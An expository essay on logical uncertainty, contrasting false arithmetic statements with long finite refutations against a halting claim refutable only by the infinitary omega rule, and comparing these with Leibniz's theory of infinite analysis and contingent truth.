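# Logical non-omniscience and statements that only an infinitely long derivation can refute

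## False statements and the length of their refutations

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from premises one already accepts, or about what a known computation will output. To distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty about the world, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, in which case only looking at the coin will help. Or they may be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π and they have not worked it out. They then have nothing left to observe, but thinking alone can and should change their opinion.

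The standard theories of knowledge and probability describe a reasoner who believes every logical consequence of what it believes, an idealisation that philosophers call logical omniscience. They therefore cannot describe a reasoner who has yet to work out some of those consequences. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, count it among the open problems for any agent that is smaller than the world it reasons about.

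A refutation of a statement is a derivation of a contradiction from that statement and accepted axioms. Some refutations take three lines, and others are too long for any computer to finish. Some false statements have no refutation at all from the axioms a reasoner accepts. When a finite reasoner cannot refute a false statement, what it should think of the statement and the odds at which it should bet depend on whether the refutation is too long or does not exist.

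### A refutation too long to carry out

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people would give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7, and the same to each of the other nine digits. They would do so even though the digit is not random and mathematicians have not proved that the digits of π occur equally often. Yuan's other example is the claim that some very large number N is prime. Before any test for divisors, a reasonable guess is 1/ln N, which is about 1/230 for a number near 10^100.

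At least nine of the ten possible claims about the digit are false, and each false one can be refuted by running an algorithm for the digits of π and comparing the result with the claim. One can estimate roughly how long the run would take, and the only obstacle is the resources it would need. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, Hacking (2012) argued that a person who had to bet money on a remote digit could comply fully with the theory of personal probability only by computing the digit, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize.

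### Refutations of no predictable length

Mathematicians usually write their axioms in first-order logic, the logic of "every", "some", "and" and "not". Some first-order sentences are inconsistent, meaning that they are true in no structure. By Gödel's completeness theorem, each inconsistent sentence has a finite refutation, but the theorem gives no bound on the refutation's length.

Suppose there were a computable function f such that every inconsistent sentence of n symbols had a refutation of at most f(n) symbols. A machine could then test any sentence for inconsistency by computing f(n), writing out every string of symbols up to that length, and checking whether any of them is a refutation. But Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can test all sentences for inconsistency, so no such f exists. Chen and Flum (2010) state this result in terms of the shortest proofs of valid sentences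 in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate*. The argument depends on counting symbols because a single line of a proof can contain a formula of any size, so a limit on the number of lines does not leave a finite list to search. Buss (1989), in *The Undecidability of k-Provability*, proved that for one standard proof system, the sequent calculus, no procedure decides whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

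If program e halts, adding the sentence "program e never halts" to the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory of addition and multiplication, makes the theory inconsistent, because the axioms are strong enough to prove each step of the run up to the halt. The run can be arbitrarily long, and no general method can compute an upper bound on its length from the program's text.

For any n, some finite length is enough to refute every inconsistent sentence of n symbols, because there are only finitely many such sentences. Lacerda's *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) gives an explicit but uncomputable bound on proof length. It uses the Busy Beaver function, which is the greatest number of steps that a halting machine of a given size can take from a blank tape. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* explains why this function outgrows every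 computable one. If some computable function were always at least as large, one could run any machine for the number of steps it gives and conclude, if the machine was still running, that it would never halt. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be unsolvable.

### The halting claim H

Some false statements have no finite refutation. Constructing an example starts with Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. PA consists of seven basic axioms and a scheme of induction. The scheme gives one axiom for each property F that the language can express, stating that if 0 has F, and n + 1 has F whenever n does, then every number has F. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but recognising them is still a routine mechanical task, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes. Checking whether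 a list of sentences is a correct PA proof is also mechanical. What follows assumes that PA is consistent.

Gödel turned such checks into arithmetic by coding strings of symbols as numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the symbols "0" and "=" the codes 1 and 5 in its version of the coding, so the string "0 = 0" becomes 2^1 × 3^5 × 5^1, or 2430. The same method turns a whole proof into a single enormous number.

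A program checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and halts as soon as it finds one that codes a PA proof of "0 = 1". The halting claim, H, is that this program eventually halts. PA is consistent, so no such proof exists. The program therefore runs for ever, and H is false.

For every number n, PA proves that the program has not halted by step n, even when n is as large as 10^100, because checking this is a finite calculation and PA can reproduce every finite calculation. A reasoner that works through these theorems will never find an exception, but it will also never reach a proof that the program does not halt.

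Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the reason. Gödel constructed a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "PA does not prove G". If PA proved G, it could verify that this proof exists and so prove not-G, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside PA, though one step alone takes about a dozen pages of what *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* calls tedious tinkering. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G" and, by the equivalence, "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

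"PA is consistent" and "the program never halts" are equivalent claims. So PA does not prove that H is false, and PA plus H is consistent, meaning that no finite derivation from it ends in a contradiction. Yet PA plus H proves that some number codes a proof of "0 = 1" and also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. Deriving a contradiction from it would require a single inference that uses all the infinitely many particular theorems as premises. This step, known as the omega rule, cannot occur in a finite derivation.

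Refutations of unbounded but finite length are easily confused with infinitely long ones, but the two call for different answers. A systematic search will refute any inconsistent first-order sentence after finitely many steps. Nobody can compute beforehand how many it may take, but a reasoner who provisionally believes the sentence and keeps searching will eventually correct the mistake. A search for a refutation of H from PA will never succeed, even with more time, speed or memory. Any ground for doubting H must therefore come from elsewhere, such as the unbroken run of failed searches or a prior trust in the axioms.

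Trust in the axioms is a serious candidate, because H is irrefutable only relative to PA. If "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom, H can be refuted in one line. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that anyone who perceives a set of axioms to be correct perceives with the same certainty that they are consistent, and so has an insight that cannot be derived from the axioms. But the enlarged theory has its own search program and halting claim, which it cannot refute if it is consistent. The same holds for every further enlargement whose axioms a machine can recognise.

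### Sorting sentences by their quantifiers

The quantifiers at the front of a sentence show a good deal about how it can be false. Logicians classify sentences by starting with properties that a machine can check by a search with a fixed limit, then counting the alternating blocks of unlimited "some" and "every" in front. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives the general definition: a Σ sentence at one level puts "some" before a Π sentence of the level below, and a Π sentence puts "every" before a Σ sentence of the level below. Only the first two levels matter here. The examples use twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13.

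| Class | Form | Example | When it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some n has F | H | every n lacks F |
| Π1 | every n has F | every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | some n lacks F |
| Σ2 | some n is such that every m has R to it | some number is larger than all twin primes | every n has an m that lacks R to it |
| Π2 | every n has some m with R to it | above every number there are twin primes | some n has no m with R to it |

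A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify by calculation, so a finite refutation always exists, although no computable function of the sentence limits how far one may have to search. A false Σ1 sentence may have no refutation in PA. PA refutes some quickly, such as "there are x and y for which x + y differs from y + x", which it refutes by induction, but it does not refute others, including H. A reasoner who only tests instances cannot tell the refutable Σ1 sentences from the irrefutable ones, because every instance fails in both cases. With Σ2 and Π2 sentences, even a single instance of the outer quantifier can require an unlimited search.

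### Coherence and logical omniscience

Probability theory seems the natural tool for setting odds on all these statements. Call an assignment of probabilities to sentences coherent if it obeys the probability axioms and gives every theorem probability 1. Yuan puts this as three conditions. A trivially true sentence has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, and P(A) is always the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). The problem of logical omniscience then takes two lines:

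- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem, so every theorem is at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1.

The first line holds because, when A implies B, "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability that B is true and A is false. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

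Epistemic logic, the formal theory of knowledge, has faced the problem of logical omniscience since Jaakko Hintikka founded its modern form in 1962. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven versions of the problem, the strongest being that whoever knows a sentence knows everything it entails. Hintikka's first defence was that the rules describe what a person can defend. If someone would have come to know a conclusion by following the consequences of their knowledge far enough, they cannot reasonably keep denying that they know it once they see the argument. Jago replies that some sentences are too long for any physical agent to read, let alone to accept an argument about. Without the requirement that the agent could accept the argument, the defence reduces to the fact that a proof exists. The phrase "far enough" also does not apply to every case. One can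 estimate the number of steps needed to find a digit of π, but nobody can bound in advance the number needed to refute inconsistent sentences in general, and no finite number of steps from PA will refute H.

Allowing intermediate probabilities for unfinished calculations while keeping the rest of the theory leads to absurd bets, as a puzzle in the entry on logical uncertainty at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on AI alignment, shows. A bettor gives probability 0.5 to the googolth digit of π being odd. One of the two parities is false and so contradicts arithmetic, and a contradiction implies anything, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. A half chance of a billion dollars is worth 500 million, so the bettor should pay that much to take the bet. The absurdity comes from giving a refutable statement positive probability while freely using everything it implies.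 H cannot cause this particular problem because PA together with H yields no contradiction, so a reasoner can derive consequences of H indefinitely without reaching a proof that it wins the billion dollars.

Coherence assigns probability 0 to every statement with a finite refutation, however long, because its definition doesn't refer to proof length. PA proves the correct value of the 10^100th digit, so every wrong claim about that digit has probability 0, as does every inconsistent first-order sentence. These probabilities are correct, but they don't help someone who must bet before the computation ends.

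A coherent reasoner can give H any probability between 0 and 1, a freedom it lacked for π. By a theorem that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, the coherent assignments that give the axioms of PA probability 1 are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over models of PA, the structures in which all its axioms hold. No model of PA has a wrong digit of π. But PA plus H is consistent, so it has a model, M, which contains extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones, and one of these encodes, within M, a proof of "0 = 1". If M has weight p and the ordinary numbers have weight 1 − p, every theorem of PA has probability 1, because it holds in both structures, while H has probability p. A coherent reasoner can therefore be certain that the program has not halted by step 10^100, or by any other specified step, and still give 99 per cent to the claim that it will halt. Conditioning on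 the consistency of PA would remove M, but PA does not prove its own consistency.

One can set P(H) = 0 by hand, but no formula of arithmetic defines a probability that does the same for every false sentence of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues prove this for a framework due to Gaifman and Marc Snir, in which every arithmetical truth has probability 1. If a formula did define such a probability, "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Arithmetic can define everything that a computer can calculate, so no computer can calculate these probabilities.

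## Derivations with infinitely many premises

The omega rule lets a reasoner infer "every n has property F" from the premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, one for each natural number. *A note on restriction rules* (2023) traces it to a paper by Hilbert. It is also called Carnap's rule or infinite induction, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Infinite induction*. The Gaifman condition is the rule's counterpart for probabilities.

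Ordinary induction also proves statements about every number, but it needs only two premises. To see why induction cannot refute H, let F(n) be "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves every instance of F, but it does not prove that F(n) implies F(n + 1) for every n, because it could then prove by induction that F(n) holds for every n, which is the consistency of PA.

### Refuting H in one infinite step

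With the omega rule, we can use the infinitely many theorems F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on as premises and conclude that no number codes a PA proof of "0 = 1", without proving the step from n to n + 1. This conclusion refutes H, which is the statement that some number codes such a proof.

There are two common ways to set out such a derivation. *The Completeness of PA with the ω-rule* (2011), a post on the blog M-Phi, numbers the lines with ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers to ω and beyond. H can stand at line 0. The finite proofs of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, laid end to end, fill the other finite lines. The conclusion of the omega rule comes at line ω, and the contradiction a few lines later. *Completeness of the primitive recursive ω-rule* (Frittaion, 2021) instead uses a tree, with the final conclusion at the root and infinitely many branches wherever the rule applies.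 Every path from the root must reach an axiom after finitely many steps, so the refutation of H contains no infinitely long chain of reasoning, even though it is infinitely wide.

PA plus H is consistent but ω-inconsistent, since it proves every instance of F and also proves that some number lacks F. Adding the omega rule makes any ω-inconsistent theory inconsistent, because the rule derives "every n has F" from the instances, and the theory already proves the negation.

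One use of the rule is also enough to refute any false Σ2 or Π2 sentence. If there are infinitely many twin primes, then for each n PA proves that some pair lies above n, and one use of the rule refutes "some number is larger than all twin primes". If instead all twin primes lie below some number N, then for each m PA proves that m is not a twin prime above N, and one use of the rule refutes "above every number there are twin primes". One of these derivations exists, but nobody knows which.

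A third quantifier can change this. A proof of "for every n there is an m such that R(n, m, k) holds for every k" may need a separate infinite inference for each n before the last one. *The ω-rule*, a *Studia Logica* article, proves that any derivation with finitely many uses of the rule can be rewritten with at most one, but that some derivations with infinitely many uses cannot.

### The model in which the program halts

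If no finite derivation from PA refutes a sentence, then by Gödel's completeness theorem that sentence is true in some structure that satisfies all of PA's axioms. The nonstandard model M described earlier is such a structure for H.

In M, some number codes a "proof" of "0 = 1", and PA's induction axioms guarantee a least such number, c. It cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA proves for each of these that it does not code such a proof, and every theorem of PA is true in M. So c comes after all the ordinary numbers. PA also proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor. M therefore contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on, which are also extra numbers, since adding 1 to an ordinary number gives another ordinary number. Together with c, c + 1, c + 2 and so on, they form a chain with no first or last member, like the integers. Half of c, rounded if necessary, lies in an earlier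 chain and 2c in a later one, so M has infinitely many chains and no smallest extra number.

Within M, the program is still running at every ordinary step and halts at step c. Nobody could watch it halt, because a person counting steps up from 0 would never reach c, however long they lived, and a person counting down from c would never reach 0. Every number that anyone could write down, including any value of the Busy Beaver function, is ordinary and smaller than c, so c is not just an extremely large number. Nobody could read to the end of the list of sentences in the "proof" coded by c.

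The omega rule excludes M, where F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on all hold but "every n has F" does not. It does not exclude every nonstandard model, however. Suppose we start with all the true sentences of arithmetic and add a new name d, with the axioms "d is greater than 0", "d is greater than 1" and so on. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and those would all be true if d named a large enough ordinary number. The whole collection is therefore consistent and has a model. That model contains numbers beyond the ordinary ones, even though the program never halts in it.

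Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026), in *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω1,ω}*, exclude these models too, by letting the rule's premises name possible extra numbers. If d names an extra number, then "0 is less than d", "1 is less than d" and so on are all true, so the strengthened rule yields "every number is less than d". That would make d less than itself, which is impossible. With this rule, PA and the much weaker Robinson arithmetic each have only one model up to relabelling, though the original rule is already strong enough to refute false sentences of arithmetic.

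### Every false sentence has an infinite refutation

PA with the omega rule proves every true sentence of arithmetic. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers in the sentence, after moving them all to the front.

- With no quantifiers, the sentence is a finite calculation, which PA can carry out.
- If "some n has F" is true, then some particular number a has F. The sentence F(a) has one quantifier fewer, so it has a derivation, and "some n has F" follows from it.
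- If "every n has F" is true, then F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all true and each has one quantifier fewer. Each therefore has a derivation, and the omega rule combines them.

A false sentence has a true negation, so every false sentence of arithmetic has a refutation, finite or infinite. The rule also never leads from truths about the ordinary numbers to a falsehood about them. PA with the omega rule therefore proves exactly the true sentences of arithmetic.

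Frittaion calls this result "almost trivial", and the argument does not help someone who does not already know which sentences are true. The second case uses a number that has F without giving a method for finding one, and the third relies on the assumption of infinitely many derivations at once.

Shoenfield proved in 1959 that a computable form of the rule is enough. In this form, a reasoner may apply the rule only when a single program produces, for every input n, a code for the derivation of F(n). The program is a finite text, so it can stand for the whole infinite derivation.

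Frittaion's proof of the theorem uses a search, devised by Kurt Schütte, that works backwards from the sentence to be proved. When the search reaches "every n", it branches into all the instances. When it reaches "some n", it tries 0, then 1, then 2, keeping the original sentence in reserve in case an attempt fails. A branch ends when it reaches a true calculation. Applied to "above every number there are twin primes", the search has one branch for each number n, which ends when it finds a pair above n. Every branch ends if there are infinitely many pairs; otherwise, the branches for numbers beyond the last pair go on for ever.

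A computer can generate this tree for any sentence, true or false, and every step in it is correct. The sentence is true exactly when no branch is infinite. Making the search computable lengthens the branches, since it has to try possible values of n in order instead of starting with the right one. Shoenfield bounded the length of the derivations by the ordinal ω^ω. Frittaion finds that the search tree for a sentence of logical complexity k has height less than ω·(k + 1), so ω² bounds all the heights. He also shows that the rule needs only programs whose loops have lengths fixed in advance.

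The program for the infinite refutation of H is easy to write. Given n, it checks whether n codes a PA proof of "0 = 1", and if not, writes out the check as a PA proof of F(n). It succeeds on every input only if PA is consistent. Anyone who wants to confirm in this way that the program codes a correct refutation of H must therefore already know that H is false.

No general test for such codes exists. A machine that could recognise correct codes could settle any question of arithmetic by generating the search tree for a sentence and testing it. Frittaion proves the stronger result that the set of correct codes is Π¹₁-complete, so no formula of arithmetic defines it. The difficulty comes from the requirement that no branch be infinite, which is a condition on all infinite paths through the tree at once. In ordinary logic, a machine can check any proof, though finding one may be hard. With the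 computable omega rule, a machine can write down the candidate proof immediately but cannot check it.

### Stronger axioms in place of infinite derivations

Whether H needs an infinite refutation depends on PA as well as on H, since PA plus "PA is consistent" refutes H at once. Fenstad, in *On the completeness of some transfinite recursive progressions of axiomatic theories*, contrasts the omega rule with strengthening the axioms in stages, which keeps derivations finite. Turing (1939) began this work. Gödel's theorem indicates how to construct a more complete system L′ from any system of logic L, and one can repeat the construction.

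With consistency statements, the sequence starts with PA as T₀, and each theory Tₙ₊₁ adds the axiom "Tₙ is consistent" to Tₙ. The theory Tω combines the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It does not prove its own consistency either, so Tω₊₁ adds the axiom "Tω is consistent". But this axiom must refer to the infinitely many axioms of Tω by some description, such as a program that lists them. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, stress that what the later theories prove depends on the choice of description as well as on the number of stages.

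Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence there is a description with which stage ω + 1 proves the sentence. This result does not let a modest number of consistency axioms settle Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* explains why, using a simpler version of Turing's trick that works on PA itself. A list of axioms can be described as all the axioms of PA, plus "0 = 1" if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this list contains exactly the axioms of PA. But the statement "this list is consistent" implies the conjecture in a few lines, because a counterexample would put "0 = 1" on the list.

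Turing's own construction uses the trick at stage ω. The program lists the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on as long as the conjecture passes each test. If it finds a counterexample, it switches to a theory that asserts the consistency of the whole collection. The collection would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the collection is consistent, the conjecture is true. Stage ω + 1 adds the axiom that the collection is consistent, and therefore proves the conjecture. The proof doesn't use the infinitely many earlier consistency axioms. However, knowing that the program describes a legitimate sequence of theories requires knowing that it never switches, and therefore that the conjecture is true.

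Turing hoped to reach sentences beyond Π1 by adding stronger axioms to a theory T. These axioms, called local reflection, say "if T proves A, then A" for each sentence A. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that a progression of theories built this way never proves more than PA plus all true Π1 sentences, and so misses some true Π2 sentences. If T proves A, the new axiom adds nothing. If T does not prove A, then "T does not prove A" is a true Π1 sentence that implies the axiom.

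Feferman succeeded with uniform reflection, which has an axiom for each property F: "for every n, if T proves F(n), then F(n)". This is nearly a finite form of the omega rule, as H illustrates. Here F(n) is the statement that n does not code a proof of "0 = 1" in PA. PA can prove that every F(n) is a theorem of PA. If n does not code such a proof, PA can prove F(n) by calculation. If n does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including F(n). So PA has a finite proof that all the premises of the omega rule are provable. PA alone cannot go from "PA proves F(n), for every n" to "every n has F", but adding the uniform reflection axiom for F allows this step and so refutes H.

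Feferman showed that repeating uniform reflection along ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)) is enough to prove every true sentence of arithmetic. His proof uses Shoenfield's theorem. Pakhomov and colleagues found exactly how long the ordering must be when reflection may run along any computable ordering that PA proves to be linear. Every true Π1 or Π3 sentence has a suitable ordering of length at most ω + 1, but some true Π2 sentence has none of length ω or less. At higher levels, a true Π₂ₙ₊₁ sentence needs a length of at most ωⁿ + 1.

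A finite derivation at a late enough stage can therefore replace any infinite derivation in arithmetic, but choosing the stage's description is not mechanical. Pakhomov and colleagues note that no single description works for all true Π1 sentences, because the resulting theory would be consistent, have mechanically listable axioms, and prove them all. A machine could then solve the halting problem by running a program while searching that theory for a proof that the program never halts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a description that works for a given sentence is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence is true, and some faulty descriptions produce inconsistent theories. The legitimate descriptions of stages in the standard notation form a Π¹₁-complete set, as do the correct codes for infinite derivations. Frittaion proves his result by mechanically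 converting each of these descriptions into a code for an infinite derivation.

H is an easy case, because the natural way of stating "PA is consistent" refutes it at the first stage, and trust in PA's axioms is a good reason to accept that statement. For an arbitrary false Σ1 sentence, Turing's theorem provides no comparable reason, because the only reason it provides to trust the specially built description is that the sentence is false.

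### Whether a finite being could follow the rule

Early reviewers objected to putting the omega rule in a logical system. Brîncuş (2024), in *Inferential Quantification and the ω-Rule*, reports that Alonzo Church thought speakers of a language could not systematically follow such a rule in practice, though he accepted its place in mathematical theories about languages. Alfred Tarski had similar doubts in 1933 but later studied systems with infinitely long expressions. Rudolf Carnap had anticipated Church's criticism in 1943. He argued that even an ordinary rule of inference is a statement, made from outside the system, about which sentences follow from which, so an infinite rule involves no fundamental change of method. Carnap's argument explains how the rule can be stated but doesn't answer Church's objection that speakers could not follow it.

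Warren (2020) argues in *Infinite Reasoning* that people can make infinite inferences and perhaps already do. Pearce's (2021) review, *Jared Warren's "Infinite Reasoning"*, sets out Warren's replies to the main objections. One objection is that nobody could finish writing an infinite proof. Warren agrees, but denies that making an inference requires constructing a proof, since students who have never studied logic make inferences all the time. Another is that someone who could use the omega rule could list all the truths of arithmetic, which no computer can do. Warren replies that this would follow only if the person could make every infinite inference, and he claims only that people can make some.

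Warren answers the objection that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many premises by treating belief as a disposition, chiefly a readiness to assent. Most people believe that 175,631 is odd, although they have never considered it, and in this sense they can have infinitely many beliefs at once. As Brîncuş explains, Warren requires that a program could in principle list the premises.

Warren illustrates the claim with an imaginary computer that tests Goldbach's conjecture on 0 in half a minute, on 1 in a quarter of a minute, and on each n in 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ minutes. It finishes after one minute and sends a signal only if it has found a counterexample. An observer who receives no signal accepts every instance of the conjecture and infers that it is true. Pearce points out that PA alone does not justify this inference, because nothing in PA rules out further numbers that the computer never tested.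 But the observer could justify it without the omega rule by reasoning in set theory, or in second-order arithmetic, where one can say that the ordinary numbers are the only ones.

Pearce finds the replies convincing but doubts that they achieve much. People seem able to have infinitely many beliefs only when a general pattern produces them, as when the last digit shows whether a number is odd. If so, the infinite inferences people can make may be exactly the ones that a finite argument, such as induction, could replace. He also suggests that an inference may be justified only if a proof could be given in its place, which would be a problem for any infinite inference that went beyond finite methods.

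For H, a program can list the premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, as Warren requires, and induction in PA does not yield the conclusion. The omega rule therefore goes beyond PA in this case. But someone disposed to accept every F(n) will have checked only finitely many cases, so they need some other reason to accept the rest. The obvious reason is that PA proves each one and that what PA proves is true. Anyone prepared to rely on that can accept uniform reflection as an axiom and refute H in finitely many steps. So Pearce's doubt seems right for H, provided that the finite methods include stronger axioms as well as induction.

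Another defence of the rule appeals to what "every" means. Carnap noticed that the ordinary rules for the quantifier permit a strange interpretation, on which "everything is F" means "everything is F, and b is G" for some unrelated object b and property G, and all the usual inferences remain correct. Brîncuş argues that anyone who thinks rules of inference give logical words their meaning should accept the omega rule, because it excludes such readings when every object has a name. Povich (2024), in *The Symbolic Approach to the Omega Rule*, draws on a remark of Wittgenstein's to propose that the rule helps give the symbol "…" its meaning, which would make it less mysterious how people follow the rule. These accounts may well explain why the inference from all the instances to "every n has F" is correct, but they do not supply the instances. A finite reasoner who wants to use the rule against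 H still has to decide whether to trust PA about numbers it will never check.

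## Leibniz on analysis that never ends

In the 1680s the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz described God as a reasoner who could take in an infinite series of reasons at once. He used this idea to explain how some truths can be contingent, meaning that they could have been otherwise.

Leibniz's theory of truth made it hard for him to explain how any truth could be contingent. *Necessary and Contingent Truths* (c. 1686) holds that in every true affirmative proposition, the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate. "Peter denies Christ" is true because the complete concept of Peter, which includes everything that is ever true of him, includes denying Christ. But then the statement looks as necessary as "a square has four sides". In *On Freedom* (c. 1689), Leibniz recalls that he once came close to thinking everything necessary. He drew back when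 he considered that some possible things never exist, such as the events of most romances, and he found his solution in the mathematics of the infinite.

### Finite and infinite analysis

For Leibniz, a demonstration replaces terms with their definitions until it is evident that the subject contains the predicate. He proves, for example, that every number divisible by 12 is divisible by 6. By definition 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, whatever is divisible by 2 × 2 × 3 is divisible by 2 × 3, and 2 × 3 is 6. The middle step has the form "AB is A", which Leibniz counts as an identity, and denying an identity is a contradiction. A truth is necessary if finitely many such steps reduce it to identities.

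With a contingent truth, the replacement of terms never ends. If the sun is shining here now, the reason is that it was moving in a certain way earlier, but that is another contingent truth and needs its own reason. Leibniz also held that every body consists of smaller bodies without end and that each thing acts on all the others, so a full reason would have to cover the whole universe. It would also have to include a comparison of this universe with all the other possible ones. God sees that the subject contains the predicate without completing the analysis, since it has no end.

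On this theory, no finite analysis can derive a contradiction from the negation of a contingent truth. If one did so for "Peter never denied Christ", it would demonstrate that Peter did deny him, which would make his denial necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Modal Metaphysics* explains that Leibniz defines a possible proposition as one whose analysis will never produce a contradiction. "Peter never denied Christ" therefore counts as possible, even though it is false and conflicts with the complete concept of Peter.

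The halting claim H behaves the same way when the analysis is derivation from PA. The omega rule refutes H by an infinite inference, but Leibniz's God does not infer anything. Leibniz says God knows contingent truths by "infallible vision", because demonstrating them would imply a contradiction, even for God.

### Incommensurable lengths and convergent series

Leibniz's favourite model for the two kinds of truth is the search for a common measure of two quantities. One subtracts the smaller from the larger as often as possible, then subtracts the remainder from the smaller, and so on. Jonathan Bennett's free translation of Leibniz's *Contingency* adds the example of 24,219 and 12,558. Subtracting once leaves 11,661, and subtracting that from 12,558 leaves 897, which goes into 11,661 exactly 13 times. So 897 is a common measure of both numbers, and their ratio is 27 to 14.

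The side and diagonal of a square have no common measure. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2, and subtracting the side from the diagonal leaves about 0.414. This remainder goes into the side twice and leaves about 0.172, which goes into 0.414 twice and leaves about 0.071. Each remainder is the same fraction of the one before, so the process never ends. The diagonal still has a definite ratio to the side. In the same way, Leibniz thought, a contingent truth has a definite connection between subject and predicate that no analysis can reduce to an identity.

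Leibniz's other model is an infinite series. *Leibniz's Formal Theory of Contingency*, a draft essay, suggests that he got the idea from his early work on such series. One of them is 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + …, whose first n terms add up to 2 − 2/(n + 1). The total never reaches 2, but it eventually passes every smaller number. In his *General Inquiries* of 1686, Leibniz writes that the analysis of a contingent truth likewise "constantly approaches identical propositions, but never reaches them".

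It is hard to say what "approaches" means here. For the series, the remaining gap is 2/(n + 1), which provably falls below any given amount. A list of Peter's predicates has no such gap. Westphal (2016), in *Leibniz and the Lucky Proof*, describes the list as converging on Peter's complete concept, but the list grows in the same way whether one is testing "Peter denies Christ" or "Peter never denied Christ", so its growth alone does not distinguish the true proposition from the false one. Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge (2011), in *Infinite Analysis, Lucky Proof, and Guaranteed Proof in Leibniz*, suggest that God knows the analysis approaches an identity because he sees that the concept of Peter is infinitely complex, includes "denier of Christ" and contains no contradiction. That explains how God knows the answer, but it gives a finite reasoner no way to measure progress.

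Leibniz seems to have been undecided about whether people can prove a contingent truth whose analysis never ends. In one passage of the *General Inquiries*, he allows a proof when a "rule of progression" shows that the difference between subject and predicate becomes smaller than any given difference. In *Necessary and Contingent Truths*, he denies that people can give such a proof for contingent truths, and calls this the "sole difference" between them and irrational ratios. On that view, someone analysing the concept of Peter cannot work out where the analysis is heading.

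### The lucky proof and the guaranteed proof

The philosopher Robert Adams asked in 1994 why an analysis of Peter could not begin, "Peter is a denier of Christ and …". The analysis would then produce the required predicate at the first step, however many others remained. Adams called this the problem of the lucky proof. *Leibniz’s Formal Theory of Contingency* carries out such a proof in Leibniz's own logical calculus. Let the concept of Peter be mdy, where m is "man", d is "denier of Christ" and y is everything else. Leibniz allows the letters to be rearranged, so "mdy is d" becomes "dmy is d", which is one of his axioms. The supposedly contingent truth that Peter denies Christ therefore has a proof of two or three lines.

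Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge argue that no luck is needed. If we number the predicates in Peter's concept 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uncover them in that order, we will reach "denier of Christ" after finitely many steps, whatever its number, although we will never finish the list. They call this the problem of the guaranteed proof, and credit Patrick Maher with raising it in 1980. If the problem stands, "Peter never denied Christ" is like an inconsistent first-order sentence, which a systematic search will eventually refute, and not like H.

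Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge's solution is that finding the predicate does not complete the proof. In discussing Descartes's argument for the existence of God, Leibniz warned that we cannot safely infer anything from a definition until we know that it describes something possible, because a contradictory concept could yield opposite conclusions. To prove that Peter denied Christ, one must therefore also prove that the concept of Peter is consistent, which requires decomposing it completely. Maher had objected that "Caesar did not cross the Rubicon" would still lead to a contradiction after finitely many steps. Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge reply that this contradiction proves that Caesar crossed the Rubicon only if the concept of Caesar is consistent.

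This solution makes the analysis of Peter resemble the search for a contradiction in PA. If the numbered list contained both a predicate and its negation, we would find them after finitely many steps. If it contains no such pair, inspecting finitely many entries will never show this. The false statement that no finite stage refutes is then "the concept of Peter is contradictory", whichever of his predicates we set out to prove.

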